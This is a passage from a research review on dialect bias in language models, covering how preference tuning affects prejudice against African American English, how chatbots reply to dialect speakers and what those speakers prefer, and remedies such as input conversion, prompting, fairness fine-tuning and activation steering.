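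The overt scores are less certain because they come from only a few labels for each group, including "African" and "European", which are not names for Black and white Americans. Barnhart and colleagues also report only one model for each method, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

To get a steadier measure of overt prejudice, they showed Llama 3.2 Vision 11B photographs of Black and white people along with SAE text. The model associated extreme traits with white people in the photographs but with AAE in text. They did not tune the model, so the contrast can't show an effect of preference tuning.

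### What Llama 3 Instruct shows

Meta tuned Llama 3 Instruct far more extensively than Barnhart and colleagues could tune their own copies. Llama 3 Instruct's covert trend was the closest to flat, but the model gave most traits a lower probability when the input was in AAE. Barnhart and colleagues interpret this as a new bias that replaced part of the old one.

That interpretation is doubtful. If AAE makes both "kind" and "cruel" less likely, the model may just be continuing with other words. It matters more that unfavorable traits lost less probability than favorable ones, and this gap was slightly larger in Instruct (0.18) than in the base model (0.12).

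The results for jobs fit better with the argument that preference tuning hides prejudice. Compared with the base model, Instruct shifted further toward prestigious jobs when Black people were named, but further toward low-prestige jobs in response to AAE. But Instruct had gone through both instruction tuning and preference tuning, so either stage could be responsible.

### Changing the data and the starting model

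Barnhart and colleagues also ran the DPO experiment with three passes through the data instead of one, and with two other preference datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and part of the OLMo collection. In nearly every model they tested, less prestigious jobs were still more strongly associated with AAE when the tweets were unrelated in content.

In another experiment, they instruction-tuned Llama 3 on 100,000 examples before applying DPO, and DPO then changed the model's associations much less. The average overt trait score moved by 0.03, compared with 0.37 without this step, and the changes varied less from trait to trait. They conclude that instruction tuning "calcifies" a model's biases. They call covert traits on matched tweets an exception, but their averages show a smaller change there too (0.05 instead of 0.18).

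Mistral 7B also changed less than Llama 3. Its average covert trait score on matched tweets moved by only 0.04.

A difference in the number of training updates could explain both results more simply. Barnhart and colleagues used 16 preference pairs per update for Mistral and the instruction-tuned Llama, but 8 for the original Llama run. With one pass through the data and the same learning rate, Mistral and the instruction-tuned Llama received half as many updates. The researchers acknowledge that training settings may explain some of the difference between Mistral and Llama. Repeating the runs with the same number of updates would show whether instruction tuning makes associations harder to shift.

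### Preference data in AAE

Training a model on more AAE might reduce its prejudice against AAE speakers. To test this, Barnhart and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to translate 74,806 samples of the Anthropic data into AAE. They tuned one copy of Llama 3 on the translations alone and another on an even mix of translated and original data.

Associations with both traits and jobs shifted toward AAE. On matched tweets, the average job score rose by 0.19 with only AAE data and by 0.14 with the mix. The average trait score rose by 0.16 and 0.11, respectively, no more than the 0.18 rise with the original English data.

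An average rise across adjectives can include "lazy" as well as "intelligent", so it is not a reduction in prejudice. There is also little reason to expect these data to reduce it, because when both answers in a pair are in AAE, the preference between them still concerns helpfulness or harmlessness. The model is trained on more AAE but gets no signal about how to judge the people who write it. GPT-3.5 may also have written unnatural or stereotyped AAE, which the tuned model would then have learned from.

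### How strong was the tuning?

Finding that tuning did not remove prejudice is informative only if the tuning worked in other respects. Barnhart and colleagues checked this by having two reward models score 1,000 answers from each model. For Llama 3, DPO raised both scores, but only by about a quarter of the difference between the base model and Llama 3 Instruct. ORPO left one score unchanged and lowered the other. RLOO raised one slightly and lowered the other, and DPO on Mistral lowered both.

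ORPO, RLOO and the Mistral run barely improved the answers, so it isn't surprising that they left most associations intact. The DPO run on Llama 3 is the most informative, and it made covert prejudice worse.

Barnhart and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes a model's original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. This reduces the computing resources needed for training but may also limit how deeply the model changes. They tuned only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using a modest amount of general preference data that wasn't designed to reduce dialect prejudice. Their results therefore don't rule out that preference tuning could remove the prejudice.

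### A larger model before and after tuning

The pattern of hidden prejudice appears more clearly in a larger model, though the test used words rather than dialect. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3 70B. Explicit prompts asked whether the model agreed that "black" was related to something negative, such as a revolver. Implicit prompts asked it to pair "black" and "white" with words like "revolver" and "wallet".

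| Test | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a negative statement about "black" | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Pairs "black" with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Random pairing would give 50% in the second row. Post-training made the model reject openly biased statements but strengthened its biased pairings. The 8-billion-parameter Instruct model still agreed with 61.1% of those statements, so the improvement may depend on model size. That could help explain why Barnhart and colleagues saw no consistent fall in overt prejudice.

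The word "black" is ambiguous because it can also refer to a color. When Sun and colleagues used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the Instruct model made biased pairings only 38.5% of the time. They suggest that post-training teaches a model to be careful when it recognizes a reference to race, and that ambiguous wording does not trigger this caution.

To test the idea, researchers copied the 8B models' internal activity for "black" and "white" from the pairing prompts into a question asking whether a word referred to race or color. The base model showed no strong preference, while the Instruct model leaned toward color. Replacing the activity for "black" and "white" with activity from a prompt explicitly about race reduced biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%.

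This is good evidence that how a model interprets the word affects its answer. It is weaker evidence of hidden prejudice against people, because a model that takes "black" as a color might pair it with "revolver" for reasons unrelated to race. Sun and colleagues count such a pairing as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial. They did not test AAE, which may or may not trigger the same caution.

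### Following bias through training

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) followed bias through more of the training process, examining over 780 saved versions of models, including OLMo 2 at every stage. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence, such as one calling people in Italy "lazy", than to its opposite, such as one calling them "diligent".

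In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining. It then changed little overall through instruction tuning, DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. Models also favored stereotypes more when the relevant words appeared together more often in the pretraining text.

Yahia and colleagues then studied the internal activity of small models from three families. They disrupted the words that named a group and restored the original activity at one point at a time to see where the preference returned. Activity copied from the base model restored the preference in the tuned model about as well as the tuned model's own activity did, and the reverse was also true. Post-training had therefore left much of the mechanism behind the preference in place.

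This supports the view that stereotypes come from pretraining and survive tuning. It does not fit the premise that tuning reduces overt prejudice. The sentences named the groups, so the prejudice they tested was overt, yet preferences for racial stereotypes decreased only slightly in the three model families. A model could still assign these sentences a high probability while avoiding them in chat, but the experiment did not compare probabilities with chat responses.

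When post-training does change bias, instruction tuning may have a larger effect than preference tuning. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports that age bias in hiring worsened during OLMo 3's instruction tuning and hardly changed during DPO, but cautions against drawing much from one model. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) cites earlier work in which instruction tuning caused most of the change in the values models expressed. If the same is true of race, some of the improvement that Hofmann and colleagues attribute to feedback may have come from the example answers used in instruction tuning.

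None of these experiments used dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* examines how models represent AAE internally and finds that shifting these representations changes which dialect the models prefer, but it includes no base models for comparison.

### Names and dialect in newer models

Newer finished models still appear less prejudiced against Black people when names indicate race than when dialect does. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about people in short texts. All 19 called people with typically Black names hireable more often than people with typically white names, by 3 percentage points on average. When the same content was written in AAE instead of SAE, all 19 called the writer hireable less often, by 31 points on average.

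Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected, and perhaps overcorrected, the kind of hiring bias that auditors test most often. An audit that varied only names would miss the penalty for AAE. But the sizes of the two effects aren't comparable. Changing the dialect alters the whole text rather than just a name, and Törnberg added AAE features systematically to only 15 short introductions.

Eighteen of the 19 models rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined, so the favorable treatment of those names may be specific to hiring. Because Törnberg tested no base models, it is only a guess that tuning produced that treatment.

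### Which verdict the evidence supports

Preference tuning does not create the prejudice. GPT-2, GPT-3 and the base version of Llama 3 all associated AAE with unfavorable traits before any preference tuning.

Preference tuning may make prejudice worse. The best evidence is Barnhart and colleagues' DPO run on Llama 3, in which the covert gaps for traits and jobs both grew to several times their original size, or close to it. But this result comes from one small model, and the rise in prejudice from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 was not significant. Repeating the run with different random seeds would show whether the effect is reliable.

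"Hides" describes what testers see in GPT-3.5 well, since a test that names race would miss the prejudice that AAE triggers. But it is unproven that preference tuning in particular has this effect, because the clearest cases combine it with instruction tuning. The word also suggests that tuning conceals a single underlying attitude, while Hofmann and colleagues describe overt and covert stereotypes as different kinds of bias. If so, training may have corrected one set of associations and left the other unchanged.

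The evidence best supports the view that preference tuning, as developers have ordinarily used it, does not remove the prejudice. The prejudice persists in finished models from several companies and in the copies that Barnhart and colleagues tuned themselves. Tuning with data aimed at the bias may still remove it, and Kondapally and colleagues tried this with some success.

Researchers could test the remaining claims by giving each saved version of OLMo 2 the same AAE and SAE texts, along with prompts that name race, and comparing the scores immediately before and after DPO. If preference tuning hides prejudice, overt prejudice should fall at that step while covert prejudice stays the same. If overt prejudice had already fallen during instruction tuning, preference tuning would not be the main cause of the drop.

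## How models answer dialect speakers, and what speakers want

Chatbots answer nearly everyone in standard English, including people who write in African American English (AAE) or Jamaican English. In a 2024 study, speakers of such varieties rated ChatGPT's replies as more demeaning and condescending than speakers of standard varieties did. Replies in dialect might not have been received better. In a later experiment with about 400 AAE speakers, participants trusted and preferred a chatbot that used Standard American English (SAE).

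### Understanding, answering and writing

A user might write, "My landlord be coming in without asking. Can he do that?" To understand the question, a model has to recognize that "be" means the landlord does this repeatedly. To answer it well, the model has to explain the law on repeated entry as fully and politely as it would to anyone else. Writing in the dialect would mean giving that explanation in AAE.

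Understanding a dialect, responding respectfully and writing in the dialect are separate abilities. A model can understand every word and still sound condescending, or misread the question and still answer in fluent AAE. Mirroring the user's dialect affects only how the model writes, and whether it improves the answer depends largely on what the speaker wants.

### ChatGPT and ten varieties of English

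The broadest study of replies to dialect speakers, *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024), is now mainly of historical interest because it tested two OpenAI models from 2023. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties of English. The messages were letters, tweets, texts and Reddit posts about everyday life. For each variety, two of the researchers looked for ten distinctive features in the messages and in the replies. Retention is the number of features in the replies divided by the number in the messages.

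| Variety | Features in messages | Features in replies | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 295 | 230 | 78% |
| Standard British | 291 | 210 | 72% |
| Indian | 73 | 12 | 16% |
| Kenyan | 90 | 9 | 10% |
| African American | 63 | 2 | 3% |
| Jamaican | 51 | 1 | 2% |

Nigerian, Irish, Scottish and Singaporean English had retention rates between 3% and 13%.

The table is better evidence that GPT-3.5 had one default way of writing than that it adapted to SAE speakers. Many features on the SAE list, such as the "-s" in "that helps", occur in almost any standard text, so the model would have produced them whoever was writing to it. Spelling also suggests a single default, since 45% of the standard British messages used distinctively British spelling but only about 5% of the replies did.

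The model mostly retained vocabulary from the other varieties, repeating words it had been given. When a Kenyan letter mentioned "nyawa-choma" (grilled meat), the reply mentioned "nyama choma". Retention was higher for varieties from more populous countries, which Fleisig and colleagues tentatively link to the amount of training text. The evidence for that link is weak, because each of these eight varieties had only between one and 12 retained features.

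The researchers then asked native speakers to rate replies on five-point scales, with at least 11 raters for each variety. Compared with replies to the two standard varieties, replies to the other eight scored on average 25% higher for demeaning content, 19% higher for stereotyping and 15% higher for condescension, and 9% lower for comprehension. Replies to AAE also scored higher for condescension and lower for naturalness than replies to the standard varieties, but they scored no higher for stereotyping and were among the least demeaning of the eight.

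These percentages can make small differences sound large, since a rise from 1.6 to 2.0 on a five-point scale is also 25%. Different people rated each variety, and the messages differed in subject as well as dialect, so stricter raters or different subjects could explain some of the gap. A fairer test would have the same AAE speakers rate replies to the same messages written in both AAE and SAE.

Fleisig and colleagues also told the models to match the style of each message. With this instruction, GPT-3.5's replies scored 6% lower for comprehension and 9% higher for stereotyping than its ordinary replies. GPT-4's imitations scored 10% higher for comprehension than GPT-3.5's, but 18% higher for stereotyping. The increase in stereotyping was larger for the two standard varieties (39%) than for the other eight (14%), which suggests that GPT-4 exaggerated whatever style it imitated. One Singaporean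 rater described the "super exaggerated Singlish" in a reply as "slightly cringeworthy". The researchers didn't test GPT-4 without the instruction, so we don't know how speakers would have rated its ordinary replies.

Dialect may also affect whether a model answers. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) draws on over 24,000 replies about gender, race, religion and politics from two open models. Refusals and tone differed between prompts in which users stated an identity and prompts written in dialect. But the prompts were synthetic. The researchers used a single instruction for each dialect, drafted with a language model's help, so the results may depend on that wording and may not apply to real dialect speakers.

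### How much of this comes from tuning

Neither study included a model without post-training, so neither shows what tuning contributed. Kou and colleagues provide part of the answer with their stage-by-stage comparison of open models. They wrote 287 requests in SAE and in several other varieties, then compared the replies:

mirroring score = (dialect features in replies to dialect requests − dialect features in replies to SAE requests) / (dialect features in dialect requests − dialect features in SAE requests).

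A score of 1 means the replies differ as much as the requests do, and 0 means the user's dialect makes no difference to the replies. The researchers left out phrases that a reply copied from the request, so repeating the user's words did not raise a model's score.

The base version of OLMo 2 7B scored 0.17 for British spelling but only 0.02 for AAE. Instruction tuning lowered the British score to 0.12, and preference tuning with DPO lowered it to 0.06. The AAE score was already close to zero after instruction tuning, so the lack of AAE in this model's replies comes mainly from the stages before DPO.

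DPO still worked against AAE replies, though the output hardly shows it. Kou and colleagues took pairs of replies with the same content, one in SAE and one with AAE features, and measured how DPO changed the probability of each. In nine of ten model lines, DPO favored the AAE reply less when the user wrote in AAE than in SAE. For OLMo 2 7B, the difference was 0.018 nats per token, or a factor of about 6 over a 100-token reply. The researchers inserted the AAE features by rule, so unnatural text may explain part of this effect.

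The models can still write AAE when asked. When told to reply in the user's variety, the DPO-tuned OLMo 2 7B used AAE features at 57% of their rate in real AAE text, compared with about 1% by default. Not all chatbots standardize every variety. Five commercial chatbots scored at most 0.009 for AAE, but between 0.12 and 0.50 for Nigerian Pidgin.

### What AAE speakers said they want

Sandoval and colleagues surveyed Black Americans about seven situations, including customer service, email and text messages. Respondents most often wanted either standard English or a setting that lets the user switch. They were more open to automatic matching of the user's dialect in text messages, but preferred standard English for email.

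When AAE speakers compared actual chatbots, they generally rated those using SAE higher. In *Finding A Voice*, 12 university students who often used AAE rated chatbots in 100 written conversations about subjects such as healthcare, education and shopping. Three language models rewrote the chatbot's lines in light, medium and heavy AAE. The students rated all of these versions below the SAE one, especially on trustworthiness and how well the chatbot suited its role. They rated heavy AAE lowest, probably because the models respelled so many words to suggest pronunciation. In a spoken version of the study, eight raters gave the highest ratings to a chatbot with an African American voice and SAE wording.

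*Not Like Us, Hunty* reports a larger experiment that measured behavior as well as opinions. It recruited 498 AAE speakers and analyzed results from the 399 who recognized which chatbot was using AAE. Participants watched two short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the color of a watch. One chatbot offered help in AAE and the other in SAE, and participants could accept the suggestion or rely on their own memory. The suggestions contained only phrases such as "I would say it's", without an answer, so participants could judge them only by the chatbot's manner.

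AAE speakers accepted help from the SAE chatbot slightly more often than from the AAE chatbot (effect size 0.12). They also trusted it more (0.19), found it more satisfying (0.20) and felt less frustrated with it (0.21). Their preference for it was clearer when they had to choose between the two (0.44). Some said the AAE chatbot's dialect sounded "like a joke", but one participant liked that its answers "felt more like me talking". In a parallel experiment, 487 speakers of queer slang had no clear preference between a chatbot that used their slang and one that used SAE, so findings about one group's variety may not apply to another's.

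Neither experiment tested mirroring. The questions in *Not Like Us, Hunty* were in SAE, and *Finding A Voice* converted only the chatbot's side of the conversation to AAE. Participants therefore judged a chatbot that used AAE without any cue from the user. Someone might find that presumptuous but still welcome AAE in reply to a message written in AAE.

Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Should AI Mimic People?*, came closer by letting people use their own dialect first. They asked 13 Black Americans to write some gossip as if texting a best friend, then told ChatGPT to continue the story in the same tone and vernacular. One participant gave the result "A for effort". Another called it "almost disrespectful" and said that ChatGPT was "making a lot of assumptions". Others wanted technology to support AAE, and many were frustrated that autocorrect changed their words. Participants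 on both sides of the disagreement about imitation cared about being understood. But ChatGPT was writing as the participant, which may feel more intrusive than answering in the same dialect.

Part of the resistance may be to badly written AAE. Sandoval and colleagues had 228 Black Americans judge continuations of interviews and tweets on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). For sounding like something a Black American would say, GPT-4o mini's interview continuations averaged 1.01 and the real speakers' words 0.39. On average, the participants disagreed that either was mocking. For tweets, Llama 3's continuations scored 0.14 for mocking, compared with −0.79 for the originals. The models had received examples of real AAE, which an ordinary user would seldom supply.

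A model could also use a dialect sparingly. In *DialectLLM*, Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) asked linguists which grammatical features of their own varieties a chatbot should use. AAE was not among the varieties. Depending on the variety, the linguists rejected up to 90% of the features, including some that people use constantly, such as "like" as a filler word. Speakers of six varieties then compared two versions of each reply, one with only the approved grammar and one with the grammar that users might use. On average they preferred the restrained version 81% of the time and the fuller one 4% of the time. They weren't offered an SAE reply, which they might have liked even better.

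### The case for mirroring

One argument for mirroring is equal treatment. The five commercial chatbots that Kou and colleagues tested scored between 0.09 and 0.21 for British spelling, at least ten times their scores for AAE. A company whose chatbot adapts to British users should have a reason for not adapting to AAE speakers.

A possible reason is that British spelling is a written standard, so using it doesn't make a reply less formal. Many readers associate written AAE with informality and closeness, so replying in AAE changes the tone as well as the dialect. Defenders of mirroring can respond that this association comes partly from discrimination, since schools and employers have long kept AAE out of formal writing.

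The user studies *Finding A Voice* and *Not Like Us, Hunty* suggest that participants may prefer SAE because they are used to it from technology. If so, developers who cite this preference to justify an SAE default are relying on a preference that the default helped create. But using AAE with people who say they don't want it, in the hope that they will come to like it, would be paternalistic. Offering AAE as an option would avoid both problems and show whether preferences change with experience.

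Mirroring might also spare AAE speakers from code-switching, or changing how they write so that software will understand them. But a model that understood AAE better would remove most of that need even if it replied in SAE. Constant SAE replies might still feel like a correction and push people to drop their dialect, but none of these user studies tested that. Researchers could test it by assigning AAE speakers to chatbots that answer in either SAE or restrained AAE, then measuring whether the participants' own use of AAE declines over several weeks.

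Another argument is that people may feel closer to a chatbot that resembles them. *Creating an African American-Sounding TTS* (2024) describes earlier research on therapy chatbots in which African American participants had the strongest preference for a chatbot of their own race. That research concerned the chatbot's racial identity rather than its dialect. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, AAE made no significant difference to how present or connected the chatbot seemed.

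### The case against mirroring

The most common complaint in these studies is caricature. In an example that Basoah and colleagues reproduce, ChatGPT's continuation of a participant's draft uses "ain't" repeatedly and includes "stay woke", although neither expression appears in the draft. ChatGPT added familiar markers of AAE instead of copying how the participant wrote. Caricature is a technical failure, however, and the ratings of GPT-4o mini suggest that models can avoid it at least some of the time.

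Some people object that a company's software has no right to use AAE. *Not Like Us, Hunty* argues that using AAE is tied to belonging to a community, which a language model can't do. On this view, even a flawless imitation is appropriation. One participant particularly disliked the idea of a chatbot using AAE if its programmer wasn't Black. But AAE speakers disagree about this, and some want the option. A setting that is off by default would let each person decide, whereas a ban on AAE replies would impose the objectors' choice on everyone.

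Mirroring can also seem to involve a guess about the user's race. People widely associate AAE with Black Americans, so a user who gets an unrequested reply in AAE may reasonably feel profiled. The user may also not be Black, or may not have been writing in AAE. In principle, a model can mirror without guessing race by responding to the words alone, as it does when it answers a French question in French.

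Such mistakes could be common because AAE requests are rare. Suppose that 1% of requests are in AAE, and that a model recognizes 90% of them but also mistakes 2% of other requests for AAE. Out of 10,000 requests, it would correctly identify 90 as AAE and wrongly flag 198. More than two thirds of its AAE replies would go to people who hadn't written in AAE. Dialect recognition is difficult in practice. Kou and colleagues found that their detectors flagged too many ordinary requests. In tests by Oh and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, recognized Canadian English only 33% of the time and mistook it for American English almost as often.

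### Three hard cases

Suppose someone writes, "I BIN on this medicine. Can I drink with it?" As in Rickford's "She BIN married", the stressed BIN means that the person has been on the medicine for a long time and still is. A model that interprets the sentence as "I used to be on this medicine" could give dangerous advice. Comprehension therefore matters far more here than the dialect of the reply, and the model could check its interpretation by restating it, as in "You've been taking this for a long time, so…"

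The evidence favors answering in SAE, since trust was among the qualities on which AAE chatbots did worst. Equal treatment would mean giving AAE speakers the same facts and warnings as people who ask in SAE, in equally plain language. If the user asks for AAE, the model could use it for the explanation, as long as the dose and warnings stay just as clear.

A novelist asks a model for a conversation between two sisters in Atlanta who speak AAE. The objection about unwanted assumptions doesn't apply, because the novelist has named the dialect, and answering in SAE would ignore the request. But the model could still produce a caricature, and the objection about appropriation still partly applies, especially if the novelist doesn't speak AAE and can't tell whether the dialogue is good. The model could use dialect features sparingly, avoid respelling words to suggest pronunciation, and recommend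 that an AAE speaker read the draft.

A user might chat in AAE, ask for help with a cover letter, and then go back to AAE to complain about the employer. A model that matches the dialect of each message might use AAE in the cover letter, which could lose the applicant the job. A model that always uses SAE would get the letter right but might seem stiff in the rest of the conversation.

The model could avoid the first mistake by choosing the letter's dialect separately from the conversation's. The conversation's dialect is harder to choose because people switch dialects for social reasons that the text may not reveal. An AAE speaker in Fleisig and colleagues' study said that AAE speakers are familiar with code-switching but a chatbot "can't make those tweaks". A saved preference would work better than guessing from each message, as long as the user can change it at any time.

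### When a preference for SAE is a fault

Mire and colleagues found that reward models score SAE replies above AAE ones even when the request is in AAE, but they leave it to AAE speakers to say what models should do. The reward models' preference is not always a fault, since many AAE speakers who hadn't asked for a reply in AAE would probably also choose the SAE one if both were equally accurate.

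A reward model's preference for SAE is clearly a fault when the user has asked for AAE, or when the preference puts a less accurate SAE reply above a more accurate AAE one. A reward model that penalizes AAE by a fixed amount could match most speakers' wishes on medical questions and still fail the novelist who asks for AAE. Suppose that 70% of AAE speakers choose the SAE reply to an ordinary request, but only 10% do after asking for AAE. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an accurate reward model would score the SAE reply 0.85 points higher in the first case and 2.20 points lower in the second. A model that always gave SAE the 0.85-point advantage would be off by about 3 points whenever someone asked for AAE.

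Mire and colleagues' mirroring test can't detect this failure, because it changes the dialect of the request without adding an instruction to reply in AAE. Adding such instructions, with replies written by AAE speakers, would make the test much more informative, because a reward model that still scored SAE replies higher would be wrong whether or not models should mirror a user's dialect unasked.

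Even an accurate reward model would serve some AAE speakers badly if developers used it to set a single default. In this example, 30% of speakers want AAE replies to ordinary requests, but tuning could remove almost all such replies. Those speakers would need a way to ask the model for AAE, and a reward model that gives credit for following that instruction.

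## Remedies and what they cost

A remedy for dialect bias can target how well a model understands dialect, how a reward model scores answers, how a model judges people who write in dialect, or the style of its replies. Improving one of these doesn't necessarily improve another, and similar remedies can help with one and worsen another. GPT-4 answered questions in African American English (AAE) more accurately when the prompt told it to recognize the dialect, but in a different test, naming the dialect made two other models rate AAE tweets more harshly.

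The clearest gains so far are in comprehension and the style of replies. Better prompts improved comprehension, while preference tuning and adjusting a model's internal activity improved style. The most direct attempt to train away prejudice against AAE speakers reduced it for some traits and increased it for others.

### Converting dialect input

One remedy is to rewrite a message in Standard American English (SAE) before the model answers it. This needs no retraining, so it works with commercial models whose parameters developers can't change. It might also reduce prejudice, because the answering model receives only the SAE version, but this hasn't been tested.

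Conversion has only partly solved the comprehension problem. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports that Lin and colleagues found significant gaps remained when a model translated AAE into SAE within the prompt. Srirag and colleagues rewrote Indian English dialogues, which also closed little of the gap in free guessing.

A converter can also change too much. *Dialect Normalization using Large Language Models and Morphological Rules* (2025) describes one for Greek. Fourteen rules replace letter sequences that differ in the northern, southern and Pontic dialects, and a language model then handles what the rules missed. The researchers had to instruct the model to preserve the writer's style and keep any word shared with standard Greek, because it tended to replace such words.

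Whether conversion helps depends on how often the converter loses the meaning. Suppose that a fraction *c* of messages keep their meaning and that the model answers all the others wrongly. Then

accuracy after conversion = *c* × accuracy in SAE,

so conversion helps only if *c* is larger than the model's accuracy in AAE divided by its accuracy in SAE.

In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025) converted AAE test questions back into SAE and found that 93.7% kept the same meaning. At that rate, conversion would raise GPT-4's accuracy on their AAE questions from 71.8% to about 77%, but lower GPT-5.5's accuracy on the AAE problems in Yang's tests from 88.0% to about 85%. These estimates assume that a model answers wrongly whenever conversion changes a question's meaning, which is pessimistic because a lost detail doesn't always matter. But a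 language model wrote the AAE questions, and natural AAE is probably harder to convert. As models get better at AAE, a converter has to be nearly perfect to be worth using.

Conversion errors are also hard to correct afterward. If a converter turns "I BIN on this medicine" into "I was on this medicine", the answering model no longer has the information that the person still takes it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* adds that conversion erases the dialect instead of reducing bias against it. This matters most when someone asks for comments on their own writing, such as a poem in AAE. Showing the model both versions would keep the original wording, but the dialect could then trigger any prejudice the model has against it.

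### Instructions in the prompt

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether instructions could help models understand AAE directly. They converted 2,850 multiple-choice questions from 57 school and university subjects into AAE and changed the prompt in several ways. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy.

| Instruction | SAE | AAE | Gap in points | AAE errors per 100 SAE errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 71.8% | 10.7 | 161 |
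| Answer as an expert teacher | 83.8% | 75.9% | 7.9 | 149 |
| Consider the cultural context | 81.9% | 74.5% | 7.4 | 141 |
| Recognize the dialect | 81.7% | 74.8% | 6.9 | 138 |
| Combination | 83.6% | 78.8% | 4.8 | 129 |

Combining the instructions more than halved the gap, from 6.8 to 2.9 points for GPT-3.5, without lowering accuracy in SAE. Giving only the cultural or only the dialect instruction slightly lowered accuracy in SAE. Both models are old, and newer ones have smaller gaps, so the same instructions may help them less. The cultural instruction could also include information about race, which a developer would have to ask for or guess.

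The models explained their answers in simpler language when the question was in AAE. For GPT-4, an instruction about readability cut this difference from 8.0 to 2.7 points on a 100-point scale, mainly by making the explanations for AAE questions harder to read. Some users may have preferred the simpler explanations. Simplifying the explanations for SAE questions instead would have made the two sets just as equal.

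Kondapally and colleagues tested other instructions, aimed at prejudice, that told models to rate SAE and AAE texts fairly and without bias. This reduced bias in side-by-side ratings and, for several traits, in ratings of one text at a time. It sometimes worked better than fine-tuning, but the results varied with the prompt's wording and between runs, so developers can't assume that a prompt that worked in testing will keep working.

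Instructing models to imitate the user's dialect increased stereotyping in Fleisig and colleagues' tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* concludes from this that prompting alone is not enough.

### Training for equal ratings

Counterfactual fairness fine-tuning trains a model to give the same rating to two texts that differ only in dialect. Kondapally and colleagues tried it on Llama 3.1 8B with the tweet pairs from their earlier tests. They used the model's own rating of each SAE tweet as the correct rating for both versions. They trained a small set of added parameters on 80% of the 2,019 pairs and set aside 10%, about 200 pairs, for testing.

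In ratings of one tweet at a time, the effect size fell for half of the 12 traits. The difference shrank for laziness, incoherence and lack of sophistication, but grew for aggression and rudeness. The paper's introduction lists intelligence and articulation among the improvements, but its detailed results list both among the traits that got worse.

The remedy was less reliable when the tuned model compared two tweets side by side. The effect size fell for four traits and rose for eight, including intelligence, laziness and politeness. The target ratings were for tweets rated one at a time, so the model may have learned little about comparing them. This is a serious limitation for uses such as hiring, where employers compare candidates. Some of the increases may be less alarming than they look, because an effect size can rise even if the average difference doesn't.

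Using the SAE rating as the target has its own drawback. Kondapally and colleagues chose it because the original model rated SAE tweets less negatively. Suppose the model rates an AAE tweet 2 out of 5 for intelligence and its SAE version 4. The SAE target would be 4 for both tweets, whereas an average target would be 3 and would take a point from the SAE writer to correct a bias against someone else.

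But the AAE rating is sometimes better. If a joke is funny in AAE but not in the SAE rewrite, training toward the SAE rating teaches the model to ignore what made the original funny. About one pair in ten may also differ in meaning, so the two texts may deserve different ratings. Kondapally and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes one dialect the reference point and could produce equal scores without removing the source of the bias. AAE speakers' ratings of the original tweets would be a better target but would cost more to collect.

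This experiment used supervised training on ratings, not preference tuning. It is an open question whether preference pairs designed to reward equal treatment would work better.

### Steering a model while it runs

Activation steering changes a model's internal activity as it processes text, without retraining it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested this on six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers ran 7,000 pairs of tweets through each model and averaged the difference between its activity for the AAE and SAE versions. The result is a direction, *v*, for each layer of the model. During use, they changed the activity *h* in four layers to

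*h*′ = *h* + β · *w* · *v*,

where β here sets the overall strength of the steering and *w* gives more weight to the layers that matter most. To find those layers, the researchers disrupted the AAE words in a text, restored one layer's original activity at a time, and measured how far each restoration moved the model back toward AAE.

Steering made the models choose the AAE continuation of an AAE text 18 to 24 percentage points more often. Fine-tuning on continuations in the matching dialect raised this rate by only 6 to 12 points, and prompting was also less effective than steering. Even with steering, the models chose the SAE continuation of an AAE text in 34% to 50% of cases. Steering changed their choices after SAE text by less than 3 points and their scores on knowledge and mathematics tests by at most 2.5 points, but Phi-3 became noticeably worse at predicting SAE text.

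Three AAE speakers compared steered and ordinary continuations of 200 AAE texts without knowing which was which. They judged the steered version the better dialect match 73.0% of the time and the ordinary one 9.8% of the time. They called the steered text exaggerated 5.1% of the time and the ordinary text 35.2% of the time. Steering may therefore reduce caricature as well as standardization, although the three speakers belonged to the research team and all the texts came from tweets.

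Steering had a smaller effect on how the models interpreted tweets. Phi-4 gave the same sentiment label to both versions of a tweet 86% of the time after steering, up from 74%. For Llama 3.1 70B, the rate rose from 51% to 65%.

Steering requires access to a model's internal activity, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial chatbots. A developer would also have to decide when to turn it on. Continuing someone's AAE text in AAE respects their voice, but many AAE speakers don't want a chatbot to answer their questions in AAE. The researchers warn that steering in the opposite direction could strengthen the bias.

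### Training on dialect at every stage

*DiaLLM* tests a more thorough remedy, which adds dialect to pretraining, instruction tuning and preference tuning. The researchers adapted Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B to Australian, Indian and Northern British English. They first continued pretraining on about 20 million tokens from 18 varieties in the International Corpus of English, a collection of speech and writing from many countries.

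They then tried two approaches. In the broad approach, they trained on ordinary instruction data, then did preference tuning for all three varieties together. In the targeted approach, they trained a separate model for each variety, using the Multi-VALUE program to add dialect features to the example answers.

For preference tuning, the researchers compared three methods:

- **DPO** learned from 11,800 to 18,400 pairs per variety. The preferred answer was a machine-converted dialect version of the rejected SAE answer.
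- **GRPO** is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a request, here four, and learns from how each one's reward compares with the group's average.
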